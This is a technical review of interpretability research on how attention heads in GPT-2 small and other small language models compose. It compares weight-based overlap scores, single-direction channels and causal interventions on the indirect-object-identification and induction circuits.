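Some of the PK edges match links that Wang and colleagues found by intervention. For OQ, PK is high between the S-inhibition head L8H10 and the name mover L9H6. It is also high between L8H10 and two backup name movers, L10H1 and L10H6, which take over when the regular name movers fail. S-inhibition heads change the queries of name movers, so OQ is the right pairing for these links. The CS diagram has none of these links among its OQ edges.

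For OK, PK is high between previous-token heads (such as L4H11 and L5H6) and induction heads, as in the two-layer model. CS finds only some of these pairs.

Other labelled edges are harder to interpret. PK is high for OQ between L10H0, a name mover, and L11H2, a backup. The backups respond when the name movers are knocked out, but not necessarily through their queries. PK also links L10H7 to L11H10. Both are negative name movers, which lower the probability of the name they attend to. Heads with such similar functions might read and write similar directions without either depending on the other.

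The 18 edges are also not independent successes, because L4H11 has a high OK score with many later heads and can account for several labelled edges by itself.

### Links that PK misses

The circuit's V-composition link is missing from the PK diagram. S-inhibition heads read the duplicate-token heads' signal through their values, so the link should appear under OV. But only one of PK's 20 OV edges joins two labeled heads, the name mover L10H0 and a backup, L11H3. PK is also small between the outputs of duplicate-token or induction heads and the keys of S-inhibition heads, and those links are missing even from the diagram with 30 edges per pairing.

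There are at least two possible reasons. The signal may use only a few of the 64 directions, in which case PK would dilute it. It may also travel partly through MLPs, since there are several between the duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 and the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. Wang and colleagues found that the model could still do the task after they knocked out any one MLP except the first, but not after they knocked out all the later ones together. Their version of path patching leaves routes through MLPs open, so we can't use it to determine which explanation is right.

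PK recovers only some of the circuit's links. Path patching implicated four S-inhibition heads, but the links to name movers that Yamagiwa and colleagues point out all start from one of them, L8H10.

PK also gives no information about positions in the text. On the IOI task, S-inhibition heads affect the name movers at the last word of the prompt. An edge in a wiring diagram represents the pair of heads in general, so it can't show that the influence occurs there.

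### Detecting labelled heads in three models

Counting edges in a diagram requires a cut-off, so Yamagiwa and colleagues also scored the whole ranking of pairs by the area under its precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of the heads seen so far that have a label, and recall is the share of all labelled heads that have been seen. PR-AUC is 1 if every labelled head appears before any unlabelled one. For a random ranking, it is about equal to the share of heads that have labels, or slightly higher when there are few heads.

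The comparison includes three more measures:

- Simple-CS applies the formula for CS directly to the two matrices that meet, such as $W'_Q$ and $W_O$. It leaves out the earlier head's value matrix and the later head's key matrix, which the usual CS for OQ includes.
- Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) is a standard way to compare neural network representations.
- Procrustes similarity measures how closely one weight matrix can be rotated onto another.

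Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the test on two larger models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. Both have 24 layers, with 16 heads per layer in BLOOM and 14 in Qwen2. Most of their labels come from *The Same But Different*, which had traced the IOI circuit in other models.

| Measure | GPT-2 small, OQ | GPT-2 small, OK | GPT-2 small, OV | GPT-2 small, average | BLOOM-560M, average | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, average |
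|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PK | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| CS | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Simple-CS | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |
| Share of heads with labels | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.115 | 0.122 |

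PK has the highest average in all three models. Its average is lower in the two larger models, BLOOM and Qwen, but so is the chance level. PK scores roughly 2.3 times the chance level in BLOOM and 2.1 times in Qwen, compared with 1.6 times in GPT-2 small. The average for CS in GPT-2 small is close to that of a random ranking.

Simple-CS helps explain PK's advantage over CS. Going from CS to Simple-CS removes the two matrices that don't touch the other head, and going from Simple-CS to PK removes the remaining differences in strength between directions. The first change accounts for about 30% of PK's gain over CS in GPT-2 small, about 65% in BLOOM and about half in Qwen. So a good part of the gain may come from leaving out those two matrices rather than from using principal angles. A drawback of Simple-CS is that it depends on a head's arbitrary internal coordinates.

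PK does poorly on OV in every model. Its OV score is 0.289 in GPT-2 small, 0.164 in BLOOM and 0.137 in Qwen, so only BLOOM's is clearly above chance. This fits the OV diagram, where only one edge had both ends labelled. The evidence for PK therefore concerns Q- and K-composition.

Qwen's scores are harder to interpret than the other models' because it uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their key and value matrices. Each layer has 14 query matrices but only two key matrices and two value matrices. Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the shared weights so that every head had a full set. As a result, OK and OV scores come in groups of seven identical values, and one high score brings seven heads into the ranking together. Many recent large models share keys and values in this or a similar way, so the method would need some adaptation before it could be applied to them.

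### A high score without any overlap

Linear CKA comes second in GPT-2 small, although 22 of its 60 edges join two labelled heads, which is more than PK has. This should make us suspicious of the test, because linear CKA can't detect whether two heads' subspaces overlap.

The reason is in its formula. Subtract from each column of a weight matrix $W$ the average of its 64 columns, call the result $W_c$, and let $G = W_c^\top W_c$. This 64 × 64 matrix contains the dot products of the head's own centred columns with one another. Linear CKA is then

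$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle G, G'\rangle}{\|G\|_F\,\|G'\|_F},$$

where $\langle G, G'\rangle$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Rotating one head's weights in the residual stream while the other head stays fixed doesn't change the dot products among its own columns, so it doesn't change CKA. But such a rotation could turn two identical subspaces into orthogonal ones.

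Suppose one head writes along the first 64 axes of the stream with equal strength, and a later head reads along the next 64. PK and CS are both 0, and the earlier head can't directly affect the later one. But linear CKA is 1. Procrustes similarity is also 1, because it rotates one matrix to fit the other as closely as possible before comparing them.

Both measures nevertheless find labelled heads in GPT-2 small better than CS does. They must reflect some property of the individual heads, and depth is an obvious candidate. Their diagrams mostly show dense connections between late layers, where labels are more common. In the last three layers, 13 of 36 heads (36%) have a label, compared with 23 of the other 108 (21%).

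Ranking pairs by layer without using the weights, starting with pairs in the last two layers and working backwards, would give a PR-AUC of roughly 0.34 in GPT-2 small. This is higher than CS and Simple-CS and about the same as Procrustes similarity. PK does clearly better on OQ and OK, but not on OV.

BLOOM provides better evidence for PK. Its labelled heads are spread more evenly over the layers, so ranking pairs by depth would score only about 0.13, close to chance. PK stays well above chance in BLOOM, while linear CKA and Procrustes similarity fall close to chance there and slightly below it in Qwen. PK's success is therefore unlikely to be only a side effect of depth. It seems to pick out heads that matter for the IOI task, at least through their queries and keys.

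### Labels for heads, not for pairs

The PR-AUC test doesn't show whether a measure finds pairs of heads that interact, because it counts a labelled head as found regardless of which head it is paired with. A measure could get a perfect score by linking duplicate-token heads directly to backup name movers and previous-token heads to other previous-token heads, even if the heads in each pair had no effect on each other.

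The edge counts are a little stricter because both heads must have labels, but any two labels count. The circuit connects previous-token heads to induction heads, duplicate-token and induction heads to S-inhibition heads, and S-inhibition heads to name movers of all kinds. Of the 578 pairs with two labels, at most 137 match one of these connections, even if we include negative and backup name movers as receivers. The other three quarters would count as successes although the circuit has no known link between their classes.

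Some of the labels are also open to question. Of the 36 heads, 12 were not on Wang and colleagues' list, and three that were on it (L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9) lost their labels. Yamagiwa and colleagues made these changes after running the model on 128 sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once, and measuring where the heads attended. They had a reason, since L0H10 attends little to duplicate tokens, as an earlier figure by Wang and colleagues also showed.

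But the revision changes what the labels mean. Wang and colleagues traced their circuit backwards from the prediction with path patching, while the new labels are based on attention patterns in random text. The new labels also include heads ranked well below the top. L4H11 gives 99% of its attention to the previous token on average, but L3H6, the tenth head with the same label, gives only 33%.

Some heads also have more than one function. The name movers L9H6 and L9H9 have higher induction scores than L5H0, which received an induction label because it had no other label.

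The new labels may have improved PK's results. The revision added labels for L5H6, one of the two previous-token heads that Yamagiwa and colleagues mention in their OK results, and L5H1, the induction head with the largest overlap scores for incoming OK connections. Edges involving either head would not have counted as fully labelled under the original list. A recount with the original 2022 labels would show how much this matters. BLOOM and Qwen have the same problem, because 14 of BLOOM's 44 labels and 15 of Qwen's 41 were added in the same way.

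The original causal results don't settle the question for individual pairs of heads either. To find the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues patched the paths from one earlier head at a time to the queries of all the name movers together. This shows that L8H10 affects the name movers as a group, but not how strongly it affects L9H6.

### Comparing scores with causal effects

A direct test would measure the causal effect for each of the 9,504 pairs. One could path-patch from the earlier head to the later head's queries, keys and values separately, which makes 28,512 measurements on the same set of sentences. Correlating the results with PK and CS would show which measure predicts interaction better, and how many of the top pairs have no effect. Repeating the measurements with the MLPs held fixed would isolate the direct effects. The experiment is feasible because GPT-2 small is tiny by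 current standards.

No published study appears to have made this comparison for PK, CS or any other score computed from weights alone. Two 2026 studies come close, but their scores are computed partly from activations.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compares interaction scores with 156 causal knockouts in Pythia-6.9B, a model about 50 times larger than GPT-2 small. When the later component is an attention head, the score is the standard deviation of the earlier component's contribution to the head's attention scores across the positions the head could attend to. A contribution that is the same at every position scores zero, and the softmax would cancel it.

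The score requires a forward pass (a run of the model on a particular text), so it already contains information about which directions the earlier component used and where. Close agreement with the knockouts would support this method but would not show whether the weights alone are enough. The design would suit a test of PK well, since one could compute PK for the same pairs of heads and see how much of the predictive power remains.

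*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits weight matrices into components that each read along one direction and write along another. Its interaction score for two components is the dot product of the first one's write direction with the second one's read direction, multiplied by an average taken over real text. The dot product is the same kind of geometric quantity that PK sums. The average accounts for how the two components behave on actual inputs, which PK does not measure.

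The study applies this score to the IOI circuit and checks selected interactions in several ways, including weight changes and attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate patching more quickly. Checking selected interactions can show that some high scores correspond to real effects, but not how often high scores are false alarms or how many real interactions have low scores. We would need to know those rates for PK too.

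### L4H7, a head that overlaps with many others

L4H7 is one of the most prominent heads in the PK diagram but has no role in the known circuit. It has high OV scores with many earlier heads and high OK scores with many later ones, so it looks like a hub through which information passes.

Yamagiwa and colleagues measured this with two scores. For the inlet score for OV, they matched each head to the later head whose value subspace overlaps most with its write subspace. A head's inlet score is the sum of its PKs with the earlier heads matched to it. For the outlet score, they matched each head to the earlier head whose write subspace overlaps most with what it reads. A head's outlet score is the sum of its PKs with the later heads matched to it.

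L4H7 has the highest OV inlet score, 228, followed by L11H3 with 181. It also has the highest OK outlet score, 264, followed by the previous-token head L4H11 with 192. L4H7 ranks third for both OQ and OV outlet scores.

Each of these scores combines the number of heads with the size of the overlap, so an inlet score of 228 could come from 12 heads with a PK of 19 each or 19 heads with a PK of 12 each. The scores also don't correct for a head's layer. L4H7's lead as an inlet is more impressive because it has only 48 heads in earlier layers, while L11H3 has 132.

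Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed from this pattern that L4H7 was an identity head. To test this, they measured how much attention each head gives, on average, from a token's position to itself. L4H7 scored 0.358, the sixth highest in the model and the only high score outside the first few layers. If attention were spread evenly over the available positions, the average would be about 0.03.

PK therefore led to a correct prediction about a head that nobody had labelled. But L4H7's score of 0.358 means that nearly two thirds of its attention goes to other positions, at least on the random tokens used in this test. L0H3, which scores 0.966, fits the description of an identity head much better.

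BLOOM has similar heads, which suggests that L4H7 is not unique to one model. L6H3, with an identity score of 0.638, has the highest OK outlet score in BLOOM, at 627 compared with 412 for the next head. It also ranks sixth as an OV inlet. L5H2, with an identity score of 0.490, ranks third as an OV inlet and fifth as an OQ outlet.

However, a head that attends to its own position is not necessarily a hub. The strongest identity heads in the two models, L0H3 in GPT-2 small and L7H8 in BLOOM, are not among the top ten inlets or outlets for any pairing.

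It is also unclear whether the later heads need L4H7. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the residual stream carries the earlier heads' outputs to later layers even without L4H7.

Suppose L4H7 gives a share $a$ of its attention to its own position. Leaving out what it copies from elsewhere, and ignoring normalisation, it changes the residual vector from $x_i$ to

$$x_i + a\,W_{OV}\,x_i .$$

If $a$ is 0.36, a signal becomes 18% stronger when $W_{OV}$ multiplies it by 0.5 and 18% weaker when $W_{OV}$ multiplies it by −0.5. $W_{OV}$ could also move the signal into other directions that later heads can read more easily, and L4H7 would be a relay in the full sense only in this third case. PK could be equally high in all three cases. The eigenvalues of L4H7's OV matrix would help distinguish the first two, since positive eigenvalues mean amplification and negative ones mean suppression.

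Removing L4H7 altogether wouldn't settle the matter. If the model's predictions became worse, we wouldn't know whether L4H7 had been relaying other heads' outputs or contributing something of its own. If they stayed the same, other heads might have compensated. A more informative experiment would compare the two routes by which an earlier head's output can reach a later head:

1. Choose a head from layers 0 to 3 and a head from layers 5 to 11 that both overlap strongly with L4H7. Run the model on an original text and an altered one, and store the outputs of all heads and MLPs.
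2. In the original run, replace the earlier head's output with its altered version only where it enters L4H7's values. Keep L4H7's attention pattern and all other components at their original outputs. Pass L4H7's new output to the later head and record how much that head's keys change.
3. Start again from the original run. This time replace the earlier head's output only where it enters the later head's keys directly, leaving L4H7 as it was, and record the change.

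If the change in step 2 is comparable to that in step 3, L4H7 is a relay for this pair of heads. If the change in step 2 is much smaller, the later head gets the information from the residual stream, and L4H7's overlap with both heads has little to do with how they communicate. Repeating the experiment with other layer 4 heads would show whether the route through L4H7 is stronger than the routes through heads with lower PK.

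## Channels of one or two directions between heads in GPT-2 small

PK may miss the link from duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads because the signal uses only a few of a head's 64 directions. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) had already found channels this narrow in GPT-2 small by splitting the heads' matrices into single directions and scoring each separately.

### Scoring one direction at a time

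Merullo and colleagues chose heads that Wang and colleagues had already linked by experiment. For V-composition, they used the duplicate-token head L3H0 and the S-inhibition head L7H9. For Q-composition, they used all four S-inhibition heads and the name mover L9H9, and for K-composition, the previous-token head L4H11 and the induction head L5H5. On the usual CS, these pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs with a random head.

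An SVD writes the earlier head's OV matrix as a sum of 64 parts, each of rank one:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{j=0}^{63}\sigma_j\,u_j v_j^\top .$$

Each part reads the residual stream along one direction, $v_j$, and writes along one direction, $u_j$. Part 0 is the strongest and part 63 the weakest. Merullo and colleagues computed CS between a single part and the later head's whole matrix. In terms of the SVD expansion of CS, this score is

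$$\mathrm{CS}_j^2 = \sum_{i} p'_i\cos^2\varphi_{ij}.$$

The part's own strength $\sigma_j$ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The squared score of the whole matrix is a weighted average of the squared scores of its parts:

$$\mathrm{CS}^2 = \sum_j p_j\,\mathrm{CS}_j^2 .$$

One high-scoring part among 64 can therefore have little effect on the whole-matrix CS, especially if its weight $p_j$ is small. Suppose each head's singular values are all equal, and the two heads share one direction exactly but are otherwise random. The shared direction raises the whole-matrix CS only from 0.036 to 0.039. The shared part by itself scores 0.125, about three and a half times as much as a typical part.

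In GPT-2 small, one part dominated in each S-inhibition head. For example, when L8H6 was paired with L9H9, part 2 of L8H6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts. In L7H9 the dominant part was part 6, so six of that head's parts have larger singular values than the dominant one.

When both matrices are reduced to one part, CS is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction the earlier part writes and the direction the later part reads. Merullo and colleagues scored all of L3H0's parts against part 6 of L7H9 and showed that L3H0 reached the S-inhibition heads through two of them, parts 1 and 2. The chain from L3H0 to L7H9 to L9H9 therefore seems to use two directions in its first link and one in its second.

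In the K-composition test, no part of the previous-token head L4H11 stood out when paired with the induction head L5H5, although Elhage and colleagues had found their clearest composition between heads of these two types. The link may be spread over many directions, which would also explain why PK is good at finding links from previous-token heads to induction heads. PK would then fail on V-composition because that channel is narrow. Q-composition doesn't fit this explanation so well, since PK is high between the S-inhibition head L8H10 and several name movers even though L8H10 has one main part. Those heads probably overlap along other directions too, whether or not anything important passes along them.

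### Removing and replacing the signal

These scores come from weights alone, so Merullo and colleagues intervened on the model to see whether the directions mattered. They measured an "inhibition score", which is L9H9's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. This score is 1 if all the attention goes to the indirect object, and it averages about 0.7 in the unaltered model.

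First they set the singular value of one part to zero and ran the edited model on IOI sentences. Removing the highest-scoring part of an S-inhibition head usually lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, but the edit had little effect for L7H3. Removing a high-scoring part therefore didn't always have a large effect, even in a head already known to belong to the circuit.

They also did the opposite, keeping one part of each S-inhibition head and removing the rest. Keeping the highest-scoring parts left an inhibition score of about 0.3, while keeping the parts with the largest singular values left only 0.04. How strongly a head writes along a direction was therefore a poor guide to whether this task depends on that direction.

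Merullo and colleagues next tested what the direction encodes. They took 200 IOI sentences, half with the subject named first and half with the indirect object first, and replaced the entire output of L8H10 with a multiple of the direction that its part 1 writes. Moving the multiple one way made L9H9 attend less to whichever name came first, and moving it the other way made L9H9 attend less to the second. The direction therefore encodes a position in the sentence rather than a particular name. Directions from randomly chosen heads, and from other parts of known heads, did not have this effect.

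Intervening one step earlier also changed which name L9H9 avoided. This intervention added a vector from L3H0's two-dimensional channel at the position of one of the names, just before the S-inhibition heads.

However, replacing activations along a chosen direction can change the output for reasons other than the one the experimenter has in mind, as Makelov and colleagues had warned. Merullo and colleagues therefore repeated a test from that work, copying the signal in the S-inhibition channel from one sentence into a minimally different one. This removed 97.5% of the right name's average lead over the wrong one, and the model switched its answer in 35% of cases. For a direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for this task, the figures were 111.5% and 45.1%. The channel found from the weights did nearly as well without optimisation, which makes it more plausible that the model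 normally uses it.

### Recalling an item from a list

Merullo and colleagues then asked whether the same channel helps the model choose among more than two items. In their "Laundry List" task, the prompt names several objects to buy, then lists all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing object. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small gets worse at the task as the list grows.

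Changing one direction mostly moved L9H9's attention to the first or last object and could not single out each object in between. A further test varied three directions together, one each from L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, with 21 values along each, or 9,261 combinations. This produced a kind of map, with separate regions in which L9H9 attended most to the first object, the second, and so on. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

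Setting the three values to suit the position of the right answer raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. On eight-object lists, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieves on four-object lists. This shows that changing the values along three directions can change the model's final answer as well as one head's attention. It isn't a way to make the model better at recall, because the experimenter has to know the answer's position beforehand.

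### How much one shared direction adds to PK

Suppose an earlier head's write subspace and a later head's read subspace share one direction exactly. Each subspace has 63 other dimensions, all of them in the 767-dimensional space at right angles to the shared direction. If those are random, the expected PK is

$$1 + \frac{63^2}{767} = 6.17,$$

compared with 5.33 for two completely random subspaces. The increase of 0.84 is slightly less than 1 because the shared direction would have contributed 1/12 by chance, and because each subspace has one dimension fewer left for chance overlap. With $k$ shared directions, the expected value is $k + (64-k)^2/(768-k)$.

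| Directions shared exactly | Expected PK | Standard deviations above the random baseline | Trained heads with a similar average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.33 | 0 | |
| 1 | 6.17 | 7.8 | |
| 2 | 7.02 | 15.6 | |
| 3 | 7.86 | 23 | All same-type pairings in GPT-2 small (7.65) |
| 8 | 12.13 | 63 | Queries of heads in the same layer (about 12) |

One perfectly shared direction stands out clearly against random subspaces, but the 0.84 it adds to PK could easily go unnoticed in a ranking of trained pairs. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the average PK over all same-type pairings in GPT-2 small is 7.65. A pair that shared only a perfect one-direction channel would fall below that average. Same-type pairings don't measure composition, but PK values for OQ, OK and OV are also far from the random baseline.

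Real channels may not align exactly, which makes them even harder to detect. If only half of the squared length of the earlier head's direction lay in the later head's read subspace, the expected PK would be 5.72.

If two heads share one direction exactly, the chordal distance between their subspaces falls only from 7.66 to 7.60. The smallest principal angle is much more sensitive and drops from about 57° to zero, but it doesn't measure how strongly either head uses the shared direction.

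For the V-composition link, two shared directions would give a PK of only about 7, too little to stand out among trained heads.

### Searching for a direction that matches

Checking directions one at a time has the opposite risk, that some will match by chance. Two heads with 64 directions each have 4,096 pairs of directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that the cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions is approximately normal with variance 1/768, which gives a standard deviation of 0.036. The largest of 4,096 such cosines would typically be about 0.14 in absolute value, nearly four standard deviations from zero. Searching all 9,504 pairs of heads for one kind of composition means comparing 39 million pairs of directions, which would raise the largest cosine to about 0.20.

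A cosine of 0.20 is unremarkable if it is the best result from a search of the whole model, but would be striking for two directions chosen in advance. Trained weights are not random, so their highest accidental matches may be larger than those in random weights. It is safer to choose directions using one set of evidence and test them with another, for example by finding them in the weights and then intervening on them.

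Searching alone is unlikely to explain the S-inhibition results. If a head's 64 scores were normally distributed, the highest would typically be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, but the score for part 2 of L8H6 was five above. Merullo and colleagues also had prior evidence that these heads interact, and their interventions didn't depend on the composition scores.

They then compared every part of every head before layer 9 with L9H9. The strongest match was part 0 of L8H3, which earlier work on the IOI circuit had not linked to L9H9. Removing this part changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01.

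Merullo and colleagues guessed that L8H3 instead signals to L9H9 which earlier words would make a good continuation. L8H3 gave about 35% of its attention to a noun that suited the current verb, such as "pork" after "eating", and about 5% to one that didn't. When the researchers added a large multiple of L8H3's direction to the stream, L9H9's average attention to the words that L8H3 had picked out rose from 9% to 12%, but the effect varied a lot between examples. On the task for which L9H9 is best known, this best match in the weights had almost no effect.

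They also recovered much of the IOI circuit by looking for heads that matched part 6 of L7H9. These heads stood out more clearly than they did when whole matrices were compared. But the search started from a part already known to matter, so the result doesn't show how often the method would mislead a researcher studying a model whose circuits are unknown.

### Directions that depend on the text

*Talking Heads* fixed the main parts for each head in advance. Franco and Crovella (2024) argued in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that the directions a head uses depend on the input, so a score computed from weights alone can't identify them. They also noted that most earlier heads write something into each later head's query or key subspace, so finding some overlap does little to narrow the search.

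Their method splits the attention score for a particular pair of tokens, instead of splitting a composition score. If the SVD of the QK matrix is $\sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, then the score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_k (x_i^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_j).$$

A term is large only if the query token has a large component along $u_k$ and the key token has one along $v_k$. Franco and Crovella treated the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise. On IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often just two or three. They then looked for the earlier heads that had written along the directions of those terms. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) extends this approach and traces each instance of attention back to embeddings, earlier heads and MLPs.

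In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied why the singular directions of a weight matrix should correspond to features, which are directions that stand for properties of a token. They used a small artificial model where they could see the features directly, and trained a head to attend when feature $x$ was present in the query token and feature $y$ in the key token. The trained QK matrix had one large singular value, and the two singular directions for that value lined up with $x$ and $y$.

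They also proved a more general result. Let the columns of $X$ be all the features that can occur in the query token, and let $\Sigma_X = XX^\top$. For a head trained on one pair of features, the direction it reads in the query is proportional to $\Sigma_X^{-1}x$. This is the same direction as $x$ if the features are spread evenly over the space. Otherwise the head turns away from directions that many other features use, which reduces interference. For example, if

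$$\Sigma_X = \begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad x = (0.71,\,0.71),$$

the head reads along a direction close to $(0.11, 0.99)$, whose cosine with $x$ is only 0.78. An earlier head could write exactly the feature that the later head needs, and the angle between their directions would still be 39°.

Franco and colleagues couldn't observe the features of a real language model, so they tested a consequence of the theory. If singular directions match features, a few of them should account for most of a head's attention to a token. They first subtracted the average score of the other positions, which removes contributions that the softmax would cancel because they are the same at every position. In the heads of Pythia-160M's IOI circuit, one to four directions were typically enough to reconstruct the remaining score. The number was also small for most heads in GPT-2 small.

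The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values, so a few large singular values don't explain why the attention is concentrated in a few terms. The concentration also disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular directions but kept the singular values.

These results point to a weakness in both PK and CS. CS may barely count the directions a head relies on for a particular sentence, while PK also counts the 60 or more directions the head isn't using. The subspace that matters for one sentence is a small part of the subspace computed from the weights, and another sentence may use a different part.

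Even a strong match between two directions has an effect only if the text activates both. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's query and key weights into smaller pieces and describes one query piece that responds strongly to forms of "to be" but has no causal importance on many of those tokens. The query piece can influence attention only if an earlier token also activates a key piece that interacts strongly with it in the weights.

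### Several functions in one head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for the directions that GPT-2 small needs for a whole task. They gave every singular direction in the attention heads and MLPs a mask value between 0 and 1, then trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few directions as possible. For attention outputs and MLPs, they used activations from an altered sentence to fill in the part that the mask removed.

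About 9% of the directions, equivalent to five or six of a head's 64, were enough to reproduce much of the model's behaviour on IOI. The masked model gave the same prediction as the original 77% of the time, and its accuracy was 70%, compared with 79% for the original. Choosing the directions with the largest singular values instead worked considerably worse.

Ahmad and colleagues found that directions in the QK matrix of the name mover L9H6 seemed to have different functions. One separated names from actions, with average values of +3.5 for words such as "Mary" and −4.4 for words such as "gave". Another responded to names more strongly than to function words, often most strongly at a name's first mention. A third picked out the first token of the text, whatever the task. These descriptions are less certain than the mask results, because Ahmad and colleagues did not establish each direction's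 causal effect on the model's output.

The first-token direction is a problem for subspace distance. Ahmad and colleagues saw the same behaviour in other heads, including L10H0, and Franco and colleagues cite evidence that some singular directions are nearly identical across several heads. Two heads could therefore overlap because both respond to something as general as the start of a text, and that overlap would be weak evidence of whether they work together on names or induction.

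In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a clearer case of a head with several functions in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model. Earlier work had described this head as measuring the width of lines of text by attending from one line break to a previous one. On ordinary text, it also has two unrelated functions. It connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".

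The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's query, key and output activations. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can keep unrelated functions separate because it can write along many directions, and later components can read some of these without the others. A single PK value for this head would combine all three functions. If a later head used only the information about line breaks, its overlap with the directions for years and long words would be irrelevant.

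Dividing a head into small pieces would not always help, though. Luger and colleagues also studied a head that helps the model select the answer to a multiple-choice question. Its activations formed one continuous cloud, and in other texts it seemed to have a more general version of the same function, finding content that the model had marked as relevant. Different kinds of relevant content had nearly orthogonal directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix brought them close together. Their best guess is that the head has a single function that needs many directions, although they examined only a handful of examples. For a head like this, it may be right to compare the full 64-dimensional subspace, since a search for one dominant direction would find only part of what the head does.

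## A shared subspace that forms as induction is learned

Comparing all 64 directions can miss a narrow channel between two heads, and searching through single directions can turn up chance matches. Song, Xu and Zhong compared the ten strongest directions on each side instead, in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025). They also tracked the overlap during training to see whether it appears when the model's behaviour changes.

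### A small model that learns to copy

The model's task is to continue a passage that has already occurred. Song and colleagues built each training sequence from a vocabulary of 64 tokens, some much more common than others:

1. Choose a length between 10 and 19, and draw a random segment of that length.
2. Place two copies of the segment at random positions that don't overlap.
3. Fill the rest of the 64 positions with random tokens.

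They then tested the model on familiar sequences, built in the same way, and on unfamiliar ones, in which every token was equally common and the segment had 25 tokens. A model that relies only on which tokens are common will fail on the unfamiliar sequences.

The model has two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs. Every training step used 50 new sequences. For comparison, Song and colleagues trained a one-layer model on the same data. After 20,000 steps, it still predicted tokens by how common they were and hadn't learned to copy.

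### Ten directions against ten

The subspace matching score compares what the first-layer head writes with what the second-layer head reads through its keys. Let the columns of $U_{10}$ be the ten output singular directions of the first-layer OV matrix with the largest singular values. Let the columns of $V'_{10}$ be the ten strongest input singular directions of the second-layer QK matrix. The score is the largest singular value of the product of the two bases:

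$$\text{score} = \sigma_{\max}\big(V_{10}'^{\top}\, U_{10}\big) = \cos\theta_1 .$$

It is the cosine of the smallest principal angle between the two ten-dimensional subspaces.

Some cut-off is unavoidable in this model. The residual stream has 64 dimensions, and so does each head, because there is only one head per layer. If the matrices have full rank, each head reads from and writes to the whole stream, and PK is 64 both before and after training. Keeping only the ten directions with the largest singular values restores some of the information about strength that PK discards, although those ten still count equally.

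Unlike PK, the score uses only the best-matching pair of directions, so its chance level is high. Johnstone (2008), in *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles*, derived an approximation for the largest squared cosine between two random subspaces. For ten-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space, it gives a median score of 0.67, with 90% of values between about 0.60 and 0.75. The chance level for PK is $10^2/64 = 1.56$ out of a possible 10, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

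| Two ten-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional stream | Matching score | PK | $\sqrt{\mathrm{PK}/10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.67 | 1.56 | 0.40 |
| One direction shared, the rest random | 1 | 2.29 | 0.48 |
| All ten angles equal to 48° | 0.67 | 4.48 | 0.67 |
| Identical | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The matching score can't distinguish one shared direction from ten. It can also stay at chance when the overlap is broad, as in the third row, where PK is nearly 16 standard deviations above the baseline. But it would detect a one-direction channel that barely changes PK.

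Song and colleagues checked their choice by repeating the measurement with the average in the last column, and with 5, 15 and 20 directions instead of ten. The results were qualitatively similar. Using the average is the more convincing check, because with 20 directions the matching score is already about 0.90 by chance, which leaves little room for an increase. GPT-2 small has a much larger stream, so its chance level for ten directions would be only about 0.20, and scores from models of different sizes therefore aren't directly comparable.

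Neither PK nor the matching score shows whether the later head seeks or avoids a matching token. Song and colleagues therefore also computed a "diagonal score" from the product $W'_{QK}W_{OV}$. It is the average of the diagonal entries minus the average of all entries, divided by the standard deviation of all entries. When the overall average is close to zero, this is roughly

$$z \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}(W'_{QK}W_{OV})}{\|W'_{QK}W_{OV}\|_F}.$$

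The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so the diagonal score is large and positive when the eigenvalues are mostly positive. The score therefore resembles the eigenvalue check that Elhage and colleagues used in their two-layer model.

### What changed at around 2,000 steps

At first, the two-layer model learned only which tokens were common. Its errors decreased on familiar sequences but not on unfamiliar ones. Around 2,000 steps, or 100,000 training sequences, it began to copy, and its errors on both dropped abruptly.

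The matching score and the diagonal score jumped at about the same time. The two subspaces were about as far apart as at random initialisation before the jump, and closely aligned after it. By then, the first-layer head had become a previous-token head, even on random tokens, and the second-layer head attended to the token that should be copied next.

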